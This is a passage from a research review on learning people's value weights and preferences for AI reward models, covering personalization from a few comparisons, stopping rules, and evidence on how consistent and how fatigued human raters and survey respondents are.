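Everyone shares the same features, and only the weights on them differ from person to person. A pretrained network turns the prompt and reply into a long list of numbers, and each feature is a weighted sum of those numbers. If the list has 4,096 numbers and there are ten features, the group has to supply enough comparisons to learn 40,960 shared numbers, but a new person only has to supply enough to learn ten personal weights. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes the same approach, with abundant data for learning the features and as few examples as possible from each new user.

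This is also a linear utility model, except that the system has learned the ratings instead of receiving them. Each answer narrows down the person's weights, as in the earlier choice between two data-handling policies. However, these methods normally use the Bradley-Terry formula, which makes weights that conflict with an answer less likely instead of ruling them out.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) tested the idea on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer saw 30 prompts with two replies and picked the better one. The system learned the person's weights from the first 15 answers. The last 15 comparisons each paired a GPT-4o reply with a version of it adapted to those weights. The volunteers did not know that the task had changed. They preferred the adapted reply 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57.4% to 76.6%).

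Fifteen questions is very few, and here real people answered all of them. But the 67% is a win rate, so it doesn't measure how accurately the weights predict a person's choices. Some of the gain could have come from changes that almost anyone would like, since the adapted reply had been revised an extra time. Giving some volunteers replies adapted to another person's weights would have shown how much personalization contributed.

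*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) addresses a related problem by separating the preferences users share from those on which they differ. If nearly everyone dislikes factual errors, the system should not have to relearn this for each new user. It can then learn more about a user from a few questions, because they can focus on matters where people differ, such as length or formality.

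The features limit what personal questions can achieve, however many a user answers. If the original annotators never judged replies to grieving users, there may be no feature for tact, and then the weights can't capture how much a new user cares about it. This limit was especially strict for the volunteers in the study above, because the system had learned its features from synthetic data. The features also have no names, so users can't check their own weights by looking at them.

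### Weights for values that have names

Researchers who study value conflicts often want weights that people can read. *MORAL* (multi-objective reinforced active learning; Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) is an early method that provides them. It first learns a separate reward function from each of several experts' demonstrations of a task. It then uses pairwise comparisons between courses of behaviour to learn how much weight each reward should get, and trains a single agent on the weighted combination. The researchers tested it on simulated delivery and emergency tasks in which social norms conflicted. The weights are easy to interpret if the experts who give the demonstrations each represent a recognisable norm.

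The algorithm of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, which asks about each value by name, also groups members of a society who have similar weights. The system then has less to learn, because five sets of weights can represent hundreds of people. The drawback is that a person with unusual priorities gets the weights of the nearest group. A system that goes on to question individuals could instead start with the group's weights and use a few answers from each person to correct them.

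Conversation, like comparisons, can get more from a short session. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Blair, Larson and Law had a language model lead people through a conversation about examples of an agent's behaviour. People criticised the examples and worked out what they wanted as they went. A second language model then used the conversation to judge new behaviour on the person's behalf. In studies with 30 participants, its judgments were 9 to 12% more accurate than those of a similar system without the reflective conversation.

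A conversation can bring up considerations that no list of values or set of learned features contains. But a written account of someone's values does not define a consistent set of weights, so the developer cannot calculate minimax regret and has no clear way to tell when the conversation has gone on long enough. People may also form some of their views during the conversation, so the language model's choice of examples could influence the result.

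### When could the questioning stop?

Most of these experiments ended after a fixed number of questions. Zhou and Biyik's system stopped after 60, Cercola and colleagues' after a set number of comparisons, and the factorised model's after 15. Ji and colleagues use a threshold to decide whether a pair needs a label, but their process continues until the data run out.

One exception is an algorithm that Zhao and Jun give alongside the fixed-budget rule described above. It works in rounds, dropping each pair once its better reply is clear, until no pairs remain. It then collects fresh answers to every comparison it made in those rounds, because their guarantee holds only for questions that did not depend on earlier answers. If people answer according to the Bradley-Terry formula and the score is a weighted sum, the finished reward model will, with high probability, pick the better reply in every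 pair in the pool.

This is a real stopping rule, but it requires settling the order of every pair, which can take many answers. Zhao and Jun tested a practical version on 100 simulated pairs with 15 unknown weights, and compared its progress with that of other methods after 10,048 and 20,000 answers. Forty of the pairs were nearly ties, with the better reply winning only 51 or 52% of the time. If the pairs shared no information, showing that a 52% chance is above 50% would take about 2,400 answers to the same question. Yet a mistake on such a pair lowers a user's reward by less than 0.1 points.

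A stopping rule based on decisions could ignore near ties. Suppose a system has to choose one reply, and its top-rated reply scores an estimated 0.1 points above the next best, with a margin of error of 0.3. The next-best reply could then be better by at most 0.2 points. If a loss of 0.25 is acceptable and no other reply could be better by more than that, the system can stop asking questions. Zhao and Jun's algorithm would have to continue until the margin of error fell below 0.1. Margins of error shrink roughly with the square root of the number of answers, so that would take about nine times as many answers.

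Zhao and Jun nevertheless give a reason to determine which reply is better in every pair. A reward model that identifies the best of three replies may still rank the other two in the wrong order, and both their scores can affect how the language model trains. This is a good argument against checking only the best reply. It is less convincing for near ties, because training uses the size of the scores, and swapping the order of two replies that are 0.05 points apart changes very little.

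To stop asking questions once it knows enough to make a decision, a system would need a definite set of options, a limit on the error in its estimated rewards, and a tolerance for how much worse its choice could be than the best option. That tolerance has to mean something to the people affected, which is difficult because reward scores have no natural unit. A developer could express it as a win rate. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.2 points means that people would choose the better reply 55% of the time.

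The options are harder to specify, because an assistant will face prompts that nobody has written yet, and training can produce replies unlike any in the pool. But a developer who has already trained three versions of a system has only three options, and could ask people to compare their behaviour until none of the rejected versions could be much better than the chosen one. The decision to stop would then also depend on what the developer cares about most, which is how the trained system behaves. When Zhou and Biyik used their reward models to train agents, all five methods led to similar performance, even though some had predicted preferences much better than others.

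A system could also learn personal weights from few questions. With ten unknown weights instead of thousands, fifteen varied comparisons can restrict all of them, and the system could then calculate minimax regret over a shortlist of replies, as it did for the data-handling policies. To allow for noisy answers, it would have to keep every set of weights that remains reasonably likely. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) takes a step in this direction by treating the factorised rewards as uncertain. The calculated regret would still cover only errors in the weights, so the real loss could be larger if the shared model is missing a feature.

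## How consistent are people's answers about values?

A system that learns someone's weights from 15 answers relies on that person giving much the same answers on another day. Most studies cannot check this because they ask each question only once. The few that repeat questions find that people are almost perfectly consistent when one option is clearly better, and much less consistent when the choice is hard.

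### The same kidney patients, up to 20 times

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the first study, the patients differed in decades of life gained, child dependants, past drinking and serious crimes. In the second, they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and obesity.

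Every session included the same six questions, once in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers swapped the sides on which the patients appeared and reordered their features to make the repeated questions harder to recognise. They intended three of the six to be easy and three to divide opinion. Thirty people joined the first study and 82 joined the second, but the results cover only the 19 and 52, respectively, who gave at least 300 answers. The results also exclude any session in which the person failed an attention check.

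Stability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated question that match the choice they made more often, so it runs from 50% to 100%. Someone who answered by coin toss all 20 times would score 59% on average. The table shows the three divisive questions from the second study.

| Question | Answers favouring patient A | Average stability | Mean time, usual choice | Mean time, other choice |
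|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% | 10.0 seconds | 11.4 seconds |
| 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% | 9.1 seconds | 13.7 seconds |
| 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% | 9.1 seconds | 12.4 seconds |

People therefore went against their own usual choice 12 to 14% of the time on these questions, and 10% of the time on the most divisive question in the first study. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 18%, which is wider than its tables support. On the easy questions, people went against their usual choice about 1% of the time or less. In the second study, 47 of the 52 people changed their answer to at least one of the six questions.

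If someone departs from their usual choice 14% of the time, two of their answers to the same question will conflict more often than that, 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Individuals ranged from complete consistency to an even split.

### Did the weights change?

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session's answers and used it to predict the choice between every possible pair of patients. On average, models from two sessions with the same person agreed on about 80% of the pairs. Some disagreement was inevitable with so few answers per session, so the researchers repeated the procedure with answers from a fixed rule that never made a mistake. Those models agreed on 88 to 89% of pairs. The researchers take the gap as evidence that people changed how they decided from one session to the next.

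That conclusion is less secure than it seems because people's answers contain noise, which would make the models from different sessions differ even if the person's weights never changed. A fairer comparison would have added errors to the fixed rule at the rate people made them.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) is a better test, with a similar design and a larger sample. It analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions, with patients described by eight features. Answers to repeated questions were unstable 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the question. Agreement between sessions fell slightly as the gap between them grew (a rank correlation of −0.12). If response noise were the only cause, sessions two weeks apart should agree as well as sessions a day apart, so some people's weights, or at least their ways of deciding, probably did change. The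 average change over two weeks was small.

Consistency varies widely between people. Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median on the stability of their answers and again on the stability of their models. When a model was trained on a person's own answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people in the less stable half on both measures than for the 147 in the more stable half on both. In three of four tests, the error rate for the less stable group also rose as more questions passed since training. A system that stored these people's weights would need to recheck them fairly soon.

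### Inconsistent raters in AI training data

People who judge AI replies may be less consistent still. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot replies to their own questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one reply "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", but with so few people, that difference could be chance. Some of the remaining 32% may be changes to "about the same" rather than full reversals.

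Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, make a broader claim, that many of the answers behind reward models do not express a preference at all. Their main evidence comes from a dataset that Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) describe in *PluriHarms*. In it, 100 people each rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues needed an indirect measure of inconsistency. They had three language models sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, they then calculated

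inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally many scores drawn at random from the same rater.

A ratio near 1 means the person's scores for, say, self-harm prompts vary as much as their scores for unrelated prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues read this as a sign of weak or absent preferences. They found a correlation of −0.65 between a rater's inconsistency and their average harm rating. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points higher on average, which the researchers take to mean that inconsistent raters are systematically more permissive.

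This correlation could also come partly from raters judging harm in two different ways, both of them stable. Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful. A rater who considers the details of each request will give very different scores within a theme, and so will have a high ratio. A rater who gives 80 to anything that mentions self-harm will have a low ratio, and probably a higher average too, because mild questions about grave subjects also get high scores.

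Research on which traits predict inconsistency fits this reading. Ghafouri and colleagues tested age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use and several psychological measures in 97 raters, and found no statistically significant effects. They conclude that developers cannot screen out inconsistent raters in advance. But the theme accounted for more than four times as much of the variation in the ratio as the rater did, so the ratio may depend more on which prompts a theme contains than on the person's reliability.

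Li and colleagues report in their abstract that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts, but the results in their appendix point to a smaller effect. The filter removed the less consistent half of the raters. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Using only the more consistent half changed the labels of 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Using only the less consistent half changed the labels of 11 prompts. The published figure may come from adding these two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%, but only the 17 show the effect of removing inconsistent raters. Fewer labels would probably change in an ordinary set of prompts, because Li and colleagues aimed for nearly two-thirds of theirs to be close to the middle of the harm scale, where a modest shift in scores can easily flip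 a label.

In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where someone scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. One person gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. A change in values seems unlikely to explain that. But because the researchers selected cases where the scores differed, the 44 cases can't show how often people contradict themselves.

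### Human labels against simulated ones

Many experiments in earlier sections used simulated people, who make either no errors or errors that follow a formula. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, tested whether simulated answers are a good substitute for real ones. They trained a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk or run, using comparisons between pairs of movements in each of ten rounds. For each pair, one version used the majority choice of 50 people, and the other used the movement that scored higher on a programmed reward.

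The table shows average performance before and after the last round of comparisons, on a scale where 1 matches a walker trained directly on the programmed reward.

| Task | People, before | Simulated, before | People, after | Simulated, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Human labels gave slightly better results after the first round, when the movements were mostly random. Performance was then nearly the same until the last round, after which the walkers trained on human labels did worse. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to guide the walker once its movements are close to the target, because the two options in each pair then look alike.

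Independent mistakes cannot explain the gap, because if each of 50 people erred independently a quarter of the time, the majority would almost never be wrong. People must have had the same trouble seeing small differences, or looked for something that the programmed reward does not measure. The second possibility matters because the performance scores came from that same reward. The walker that people trained to walk, for instance, ran instead, with both feet leaving the ground. Training only on the pairs where people strongly agreed did not meaningfully improve the results.

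Simulated answers are therefore reasonable for a first comparison of methods, but they can make the final stage of learning look too easy. Incremental elicitation may be especially prone to this problem. The algorithm in the heart-transplant study selects pairs of outcomes that score equally under its current estimate of the weights, so the pairs get closer to true ties as the estimate improves. When only one person answers, there is also no majority to correct mistakes. Question counts from error-free simulations are best treated as minimums.

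### Why the same person answers differently

People can answer inconsistently for several reasons, and the system needs to respond differently to each. Each cause should produce a different pattern of answers when questions are repeated.

| Cause | What the person does | What repeated questions would show |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Misreads the question or presses the wrong button | Errors even on easy questions, which the person corrects when asked to confirm |
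| Near tie | Values both options about equally | Changes in both directions, only on close questions |
| Changing weights | Cares more about one value than before | Several answers that move together, in favour of the same value |
| Preference formed while answering | Works out a view during the questions | Early answers that vary with wording or question order, and later ones that settle |
| Missing consideration | Judges by something the utility model leaves out | Stable answers that the fitted weights fail to predict |

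Slips seem to explain little of the inconsistency in the kidney studies. The error rate on easy questions was about 1% at most. If people slipped equally often on every question, slips would explain less than a tenth of the inconsistency on divisive questions in the second study. Participants in that study also had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Haste is also an unlikely cause, because people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. But these participants had passed attention checks and stayed for many sessions, so slips may be more common among ordinary users.

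There is stronger evidence that people answer less consistently when two options are nearly tied. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's fitted weights to score both patients, and found that answers were more stable when the scores were further apart (a correlation of 0.43 on the divisive questions). This test is slightly circular, because the repeated answers helped to determine the weights, and a person who keeps switching between two patients will seem to value them equally. Keswani and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting the weights only to the other questions, and also found less stability on close calls. Both studies forced people to choose, so someone who was indifferent may have switched patients without changing their mind. An option such as "too close to call" would let people say they were indifferent.

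A change in a weight is easiest to recognise when several questions depend on it. For example, the person with a privacy weight of 0.6 scores the four data-handling policies 6.6, 6, 6.4 and 7. If the weight rises to 0.72, the scores become 6.12, 7.2, 6.88 and 7. This reverses the person's preference in four of the six pairwise comparisons, each time in favour of the policy with more privacy. Response noise would be unlikely to produce four changes in the same direction. A system that repeats only one question can't detect this pattern.

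It is harder to tell whether people form their preferences as they answer. In Keswani and colleagues' study, the 196 people with the more stable answers tended to rely on fewer features in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have been saving effort, which would count as an effect of fatigue. The system should use the later answers in the first case and the earlier ones in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot settle this from choices alone and also need to ask people for their reasons.

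Researchers can also test consistency by changing a question's wording. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent, but a person's two harm ratings differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 and 0 to two requests for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. A preference that depends so heavily on phrasing was probably not settled beforehand. But one of the reactor prompts scored 15 points higher on average, so many raters may have seen a real difference between them. A cleaner test would give people the same questions in different random orders, because a settled preference should lead to much the same weights in any order.

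A system that never repeats a question can misclassify a missing consideration as noise. In the heart-transplant study, the weights predicted 80% of people's clear choices. How good that is depends on how often those people would have repeated their answers. Suppose they choose their usual option with probability p each time. Two answers to the same question then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and even a perfect model predicts an answer correctly only with probability p. If people repeated 68% of their answers, p would be 0.8, and no model could have beaten the weights. If they repeated 82%, p would be 0.9, and half of the errors would come from something the weighted sum leaves out.

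### Disagreement between people

In the second divisive kidney question, 53% of all answers favoured patient A, but individuals gave their usual answer 86% of the time. Most people therefore had a fairly steady view, and they disagreed with each other. With only one answer per person, researchers could not have distinguished this disagreement from everyone guessing.

When one person answers the same question differently at different times, a system can repeat the question and take the more frequent answer. Repetition doesn't help when people hold different values, so someone has to decide whether to learn separate weights or combine the values in some way.

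People can be consistent with themselves and still disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar pairs of AI replies were on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again, no rating changed by more than one point. Agreement between raters was much weaker, between 0.33 and 0.61 on a measure where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters were judging similarity, though, and judgments about values may be less stable.

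Raters' backgrounds also explain some of the disagreement. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse tended to rate prompts as more harmful, while more educated people tended to rate them as less harmful. Such traits alone explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, but fitting safety models to individual raters improved the models' predictions.

In the kidney study, models of different people agreed on 73 to 75% of patient pairs, while models of the same person from two different sessions agreed on about 80%. This comparison understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the models of different people each used all of a person's sessions, while the models of the same person each used only one. Random error therefore lowered people's agreement with themselves more than their agreement with others.

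Repeating questions cannot reveal every kind of disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will give the same answers next week, but their answers conflict because they interpret the word differently. A researcher would have to ask each of them what the word means to discover the difference.

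## Do answers get worse as people tire?

People may also contradict an earlier answer because they are tired when the question is repeated. Fatigue here means any change in the quality or manner of someone's answers caused by how many questions they have already answered. In surveys of up to about 16 questions, most researchers have found little or no decline, and some have found that the first answer is the least reliable. People who label search results for hours do seem to answer differently as they go on, but researchers have made very few direct measurements of fatigue in people who judge AI outputs.

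### What fatigue would look like

A tired person might start to answer at random. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a model of people who compare AI replies, assumes that an annotator judges each pair carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. If a careful annotator would pick a certain reply with probability p, the actual probability is

ηp + (1 − η)/2.

With p = 0.9, this is 86% when η is 0.9 and 70% when η is 0.5. The model keeps η the same for every question, but a tiring annotator's η would fall.

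A tired person might instead save effort by looking at only one criterion. In the four-policy example, a person with a privacy weight of 0.6 who began to look only at privacy would always pick P2 over P4, just like someone with a weight above 0.7. These answers would be consistent, so checking for random errors would not reveal the problem. If tired people answered "no preference" more often, the system would get less information but would not be misled as badly. Faster answers are harder to interpret, because people also speed up with practice.

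Finally, people might quit, as nearly half of those who started the heart-transplant survey did. This can hide fatigue from researchers who analyse only finishers. Suppose 100 people start a survey. Half make errors 5% of the time throughout, while the other half tire, and their error rate rises from 5% to 25% by question 20. If everyone stayed, the average error rate at question 20 would be 15%. If 40 of the 50 people who tire quit before then, the average among those left would be 8.3%. If all 50 quit, it would be 5%, and the survey would show no fatigue.

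### Surveys about trade-offs

Most of the evidence comes from stated-choice surveys, in which people choose between hypothetical options, such as a fast toll road and a slower free one. To measure error, researchers estimate a scale λₜ for each position t in the series:

utility of an option in question t = λₜ × (weighted sum of its attributes) + random error.

If the decisiveness number in the Bradley-Terry formula falls from 1 to 0.5, the chance of picking an option that is 1 point better falls from 73% to 62%.

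Concern about long surveys goes back largely to Bradley and Daly (1994), who reported that the scale fell significantly over a series of up to 16 choices. In *Not bored yet*, Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012) analysed five travel surveys in which each person saw the questions in random order, so hard questions did not cluster at either end. The table shows the scale at the last question for seven of their samples, under their simpler model.

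| Sample | People | Questions each | Scale at last question (first = 1) | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta toll road, sample 1 | 1,563 | 8 | 1.00 | No |
| Atlanta toll road, sample 2 | 1,146 | 8 | 1.17 | Yes |
| Atlanta toll road, sample 3 | 1,110 | 8 | 1.23 | Yes |
| British rail travel | 397 | 15 | 1.61 | No |
| Danish commuters | 472 | Up to 8 | 1.21 | No |
| Danish non-commuters | 1,725 | Up to 8 | 0.61 | Yes |
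| Sydney commuters | 237 | 16 | 1.34 | No |

In the third Atlanta sample, the increase to 1.23 would raise a 73% chance of picking the better option to 77%. People in two other Australian samples also answered 16 questions each, and their answers showed no steady decline.

The Danish non-commuters seem to be an exception because their scale fell sharply after the first question, to 0.35 in the second. But it was higher in every later question and showed no steady decline. In the first question, they picked the left-hand option so often that their choices were easy to predict, so a high scale can reflect a habit instead of careful judgment.

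Hess and colleagues also checked whether people changed what they paid attention to. In the British survey, people became more sensitive to time, cost and safety, rather than narrowing down to one criterion. In every survey, allowing for changes in scale made almost no difference to the estimated trade-offs.

These samples may leave out people who got tired and quit. The three Australian samples contain exactly 16 answers per person, so they include nobody who stopped partway. But interviewers conducted those surveys in person, which probably kept most people from quitting.

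Bradley and Daly gave each person nine options and asked about random pairs until the answers implied a complete ranking. Hess and colleagues suggest that seeing the same options repeatedly may have bored people. Incremental elicitation also repeats options, since the current recommendation often appears in consecutive questions. Bradley and Daly's survey, the best-known evidence of fatigue, therefore resembled incremental elicitation more closely than most surveys that found no fatigue.

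Hess and colleagues reviewed other surveys and found no clear limit on the number of questions. In surveys with four to eight questions, answers mostly stayed the same or improved. In three longer ones, people learned over the first six, nine or ten questions, and two of those surveys then showed fatigue. In another, answers to the sixteenth and last question were the most reliable. Even in a survey with 96 questions, the scale, which is higher when answers are less random, rose before it fell.

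The effect of fatigue may also depend on how people take the survey. Savage and Waldman (2008), in *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments*, asked people about high-speed internet services by post and online. The postal answers stayed consistent throughout the series, but the online answers got worse. People who answer by post can stop and come back later, which may have helped. An AI system would normally ask its questions on a screen, so the online result is more relevant here.

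### 240 choices in one session

Witzig (2024), in *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences*, tested a much longer series. In a laboratory, 300 students each made 240 choices between taking one sum of money for themselves and giving another sum to someone else. Each of 48 pairs of sums appeared five times, in random order, so Witzig could measure inconsistency directly. If fatigue made people less consistent, their five answers to a pair should have varied more when the fifth came later in the session. Witzig found no such increase, either in these choices or in 200 further questions about which of two numbers was larger.

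This test is less sensitive than you would expect from the number of choices. When five repeats of a pair are spread at random over 240 choices, the fifth comes after choice 150 about 90% of the time. The test therefore mostly compares pairs whose last repeat came late with pairs whose last repeat came a little later. It is good evidence against a sharp rise in inconsistency towards the end, but it could have missed a slow rise over the whole session.

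The students also had breaks and 12 practice choices, and they knew that one of their decisions would be carried out with real money. Someone answering an assistant's questions about privacy at the end of a working day might tire sooner.

### People who label for hours

Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, studied the scores that paid judges gave web pages for Microsoft's Bing search engine. On a scale from 0 to 100, scores rose by about 1.1 points per hour of work, and consecutive scores became more alike. Judges also took an average of 0.16 seconds less on each score than on the one before. Practice could explain the speed, but the researchers argue that the three changes together suggest less mental effort, because a tired judge may assume that a page is adequate instead of checking it. The judges were trained and regularly audited, and they had little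 reason to rush because they were paid by the hour.

The drift is small compared with other influences on the same judges. Scores given at 2 p.m. were almost 2 points above average, and scores given between 2 and 6 a.m. were well below it. Survey design can shift ratings too. In *Meeting Effectiveness and Inclusiveness*, Hosseinkashi, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) collected about 15,000 ratings of workplace meetings and found that people tended to avoid poor ratings, partly because of how the survey was designed and deployed. A change in average ratings therefore doesn't establish fatigue on its own.

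A drift towards good scores would matter less in pairwise comparisons, where it would help both options equally. But a tired person could keep choosing the same side. In *SIPO* (2025), a study of image generators, people made 200 comparisons. The study randomised the sides for each pair and discarded answers from anyone who almost always picked one side. Randomising the sides turns this habit into random error, which extra answers can average out.

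Repetition is also a warning sign when people label items one at a time. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, while agreement between the annotators fell. The researchers call this "autopilot", but a change in the texts could also lengthen the runs. If three labels occur in random order, the average run is 1.5 when they are equally common and 1.8 when one applies to 60% of the texts and the others to 20% each, even if the annotator is fully attentive.

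There is much less evidence about people who compare the outputs of language models. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that quality fell by 0.08 per hour when annotators chose between two outputs, by 0.06 when they used a five-point scale, and by 0.03 when they used a format that also records hesitation. Each group had only five annotators, so one or two unusually tired people could account for the differences. The researchers had also designed the format that showed the smallest decline.

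Response times are easier to collect but are weaker evidence of quality. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) logged how long each participant spent on 60 pairs of stories. One annotator worked much faster than might be expected but at a steady pace, and the researchers kept that person's answers partly because the pace was steady. A steady pace is some evidence that a person didn't rush more as the task went on, but they could still have been careless throughout.

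### The rater state hypothesis

Annotators' working conditions could also affect their answers, largely regardless of how many questions they answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that long exposure to stressful or distressing conditions could change what annotators prefer. They call a lasting change of this kind a rater state shift. It might come from upsetting material in the comparisons or from other work annotators do for the same employer, such as moderating violent content.

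For example, an annotator might prefer a measured reply to an instantly comforting one 60% of the time when calm, but only 40% of the time under strain. If half the comparisons come from people under strain, the measured reply wins 50% overall, and collecting more answers under the same conditions will not restore the 60% rate. Agreement checks may miss the problem, because annotators under the same strain could agree with one another. A reward model would learn the shifted preference, and training could then exaggerate it.

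Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis and have no data to show it happens. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less from people who rank AI replies. They make five testable predictions, with threshold effect sizes for an initial audit, and say that some of the tests need data that only companies hold.

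They also plan a pilot study of publicly available models to measure features such as how quickly a reply offers emotional validation. Even a clear result would not identify the cause, because a model could learn the same style from its original training texts or from annotators who simply like it. A more direct test would have the same people compare replies after a distressing task on one day and after a neutral task on another.

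### Late errors and early errors

If fatigue does set in, a short series avoids most of it. Suppose a person's error rate is 5% on the first question and rises by half a percentage point with each further question. The expected number of wrong answers in n questions is

0.05n + 0.005 × n(n − 1)/2,

which is about 0.7 for 10 questions and 5.9 for 40. Without fatigue, a steady 5% would give 0.5 and 2. Fatigue therefore adds only about 0.2 wrong answers to the short series but 3.9 to the long one.

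Several surveys suggest that people are instead least reliable at the start. In *The first time is the hardest*, Carlsson, Mørkbak and Olsen (2010) asked people to make 16 choices between chicken breast fillets, with the last eight questions repeating the first eight. Answers in the second half contained less random error, and the researchers traced the difference to the first question, which had significantly more error than any that followed. They found no sign of fatigue. People also seemed willing to pay more for two of the four attributes in the second half, but these differences lost significance when the researchers left out the first question.

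This pattern changes the argument for a short series of questions. The table adds an invented person whose error rate starts at 20% and falls by 5 percentage points per question until it reaches 5%.

| Error rate | Expected errors in 10 questions | Expected errors in 40 questions | Chance of an error in the first three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 0.5 | 2.0 | 14% |
| 5%, rising by half a point per question | 0.7 | 5.9 | 16% |
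| 20%, falling to 5% by the fourth question | 0.8 | 2.3 | 39% |

Early errors are especially harmful in incremental elicitation because the first answers are used to choose all the later questions. For the person with a privacy weight of 0.9, a single answer settled which policy to adopt, so the choice would have rested on their least practised answer. In a reward model's training data, each of an annotator's first few comparisons usually counts no more than any of the hundreds that follow.

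Earlier questions can also influence later answers. In *Ordering anomalies in choice experiments* (Day and Pinto Prades, 2010), answers depended on the order of the questions, not only on how far into the series each one came. Survey researchers can reduce this problem by giving people different random orders and averaging the results. This is harder in incremental elicitation because each new question depends on the answers to earlier ones.

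### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The surveys give some support for practice questions. In Carlsson and colleagues' survey, ignoring the first answer removed the significant differences between the two halves. The Danish non-commuters' strong tendency to pick the left-hand option weakened after one question. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not compare people who had practised with people who had not. Still, one practice question adds little work, even to a series of ten. It should resemble the real questions, so that people learn how to weigh the options as well as where to click.

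Showing people the choices in advance may be less effective. *Ordering effects and choice set awareness in repeat-response stated preference studies* (Day, Bateman and colleagues, 2012) describes a survey about tap water in which some participants saw the choices in advance. This changed the effects of question order but did not remove them. Incremental elicitation could not show people the choices in advance, although it could show them the range of options before it started.

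Witzig's experiment provides stronger evidence for making questions easier. Half of the students, chosen at random, saw each amount of money as two numbers they had to add. Their choices were less sensitive to the amounts, and Witzig used a model to estimate the noise in how they perceived the payments at 0.40, compared with 0.31 for the other students. They also chose to give the money away slightly more often, 57% of the time compared with 55%. This difference is less certain because the test treated every choice as independent, even though each student made 240.

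So a system should do the arithmetic for the person, for example by showing how much one policy gains on each value compared with another. This reduces errors from the first question onwards, but the experiment does not show that it delays fatigue. The students who had to add rated their tiredness at 4.8 out of 10, against 4.3 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance, and their inconsistency grew no faster. A system cannot remove all the difficulty, because comparisons between options of nearly equal utility are often the most informative.

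Less evidence supports making sessions as short as possible. Hess and colleagues describe a survey by Bech and colleagues (2010) that gave different groups 5, 9, 13 or 17 questions. Compared with the 5-question group, random error was slightly higher with 17 questions but lower with 9, perhaps because people who answered only 5 had little time to learn. Splitting a long series over several days avoids tiring people in one session, but their weights may change between sessions.

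Breaks are a sensible precaution, though these studies did not test whether they help. Witzig's students had breaks and showed no rise in inconsistency, and the annotators in *SIPO* could stop whenever they liked, but neither study had a comparison group without breaks.

A project with many annotators could also send each item to someone who is alert. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, found that taking mood and fatigue into account reduced labelling errors. But the annotators were simulated, and the simulation assumed that fatigue would lower their performance by 2% or 4%, so the result does not show how much errors would fall with real annotators. This approach also does not help a system that needs to know one person's weights, since nobody else can answer for them.

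Repeating questions can reveal whether answers get worse. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a writing habit in research papers, hid 80 repeats among the items that two annotators labelled. One gave the same label 61 times and the other 67 times. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, which looks more like random error than a drift in one direction. The second used "annoying" more often in a batch labelled on a later day, but the rate stayed flat within each batch. This suggests the days differed, rather than that fatigue grew within a session.

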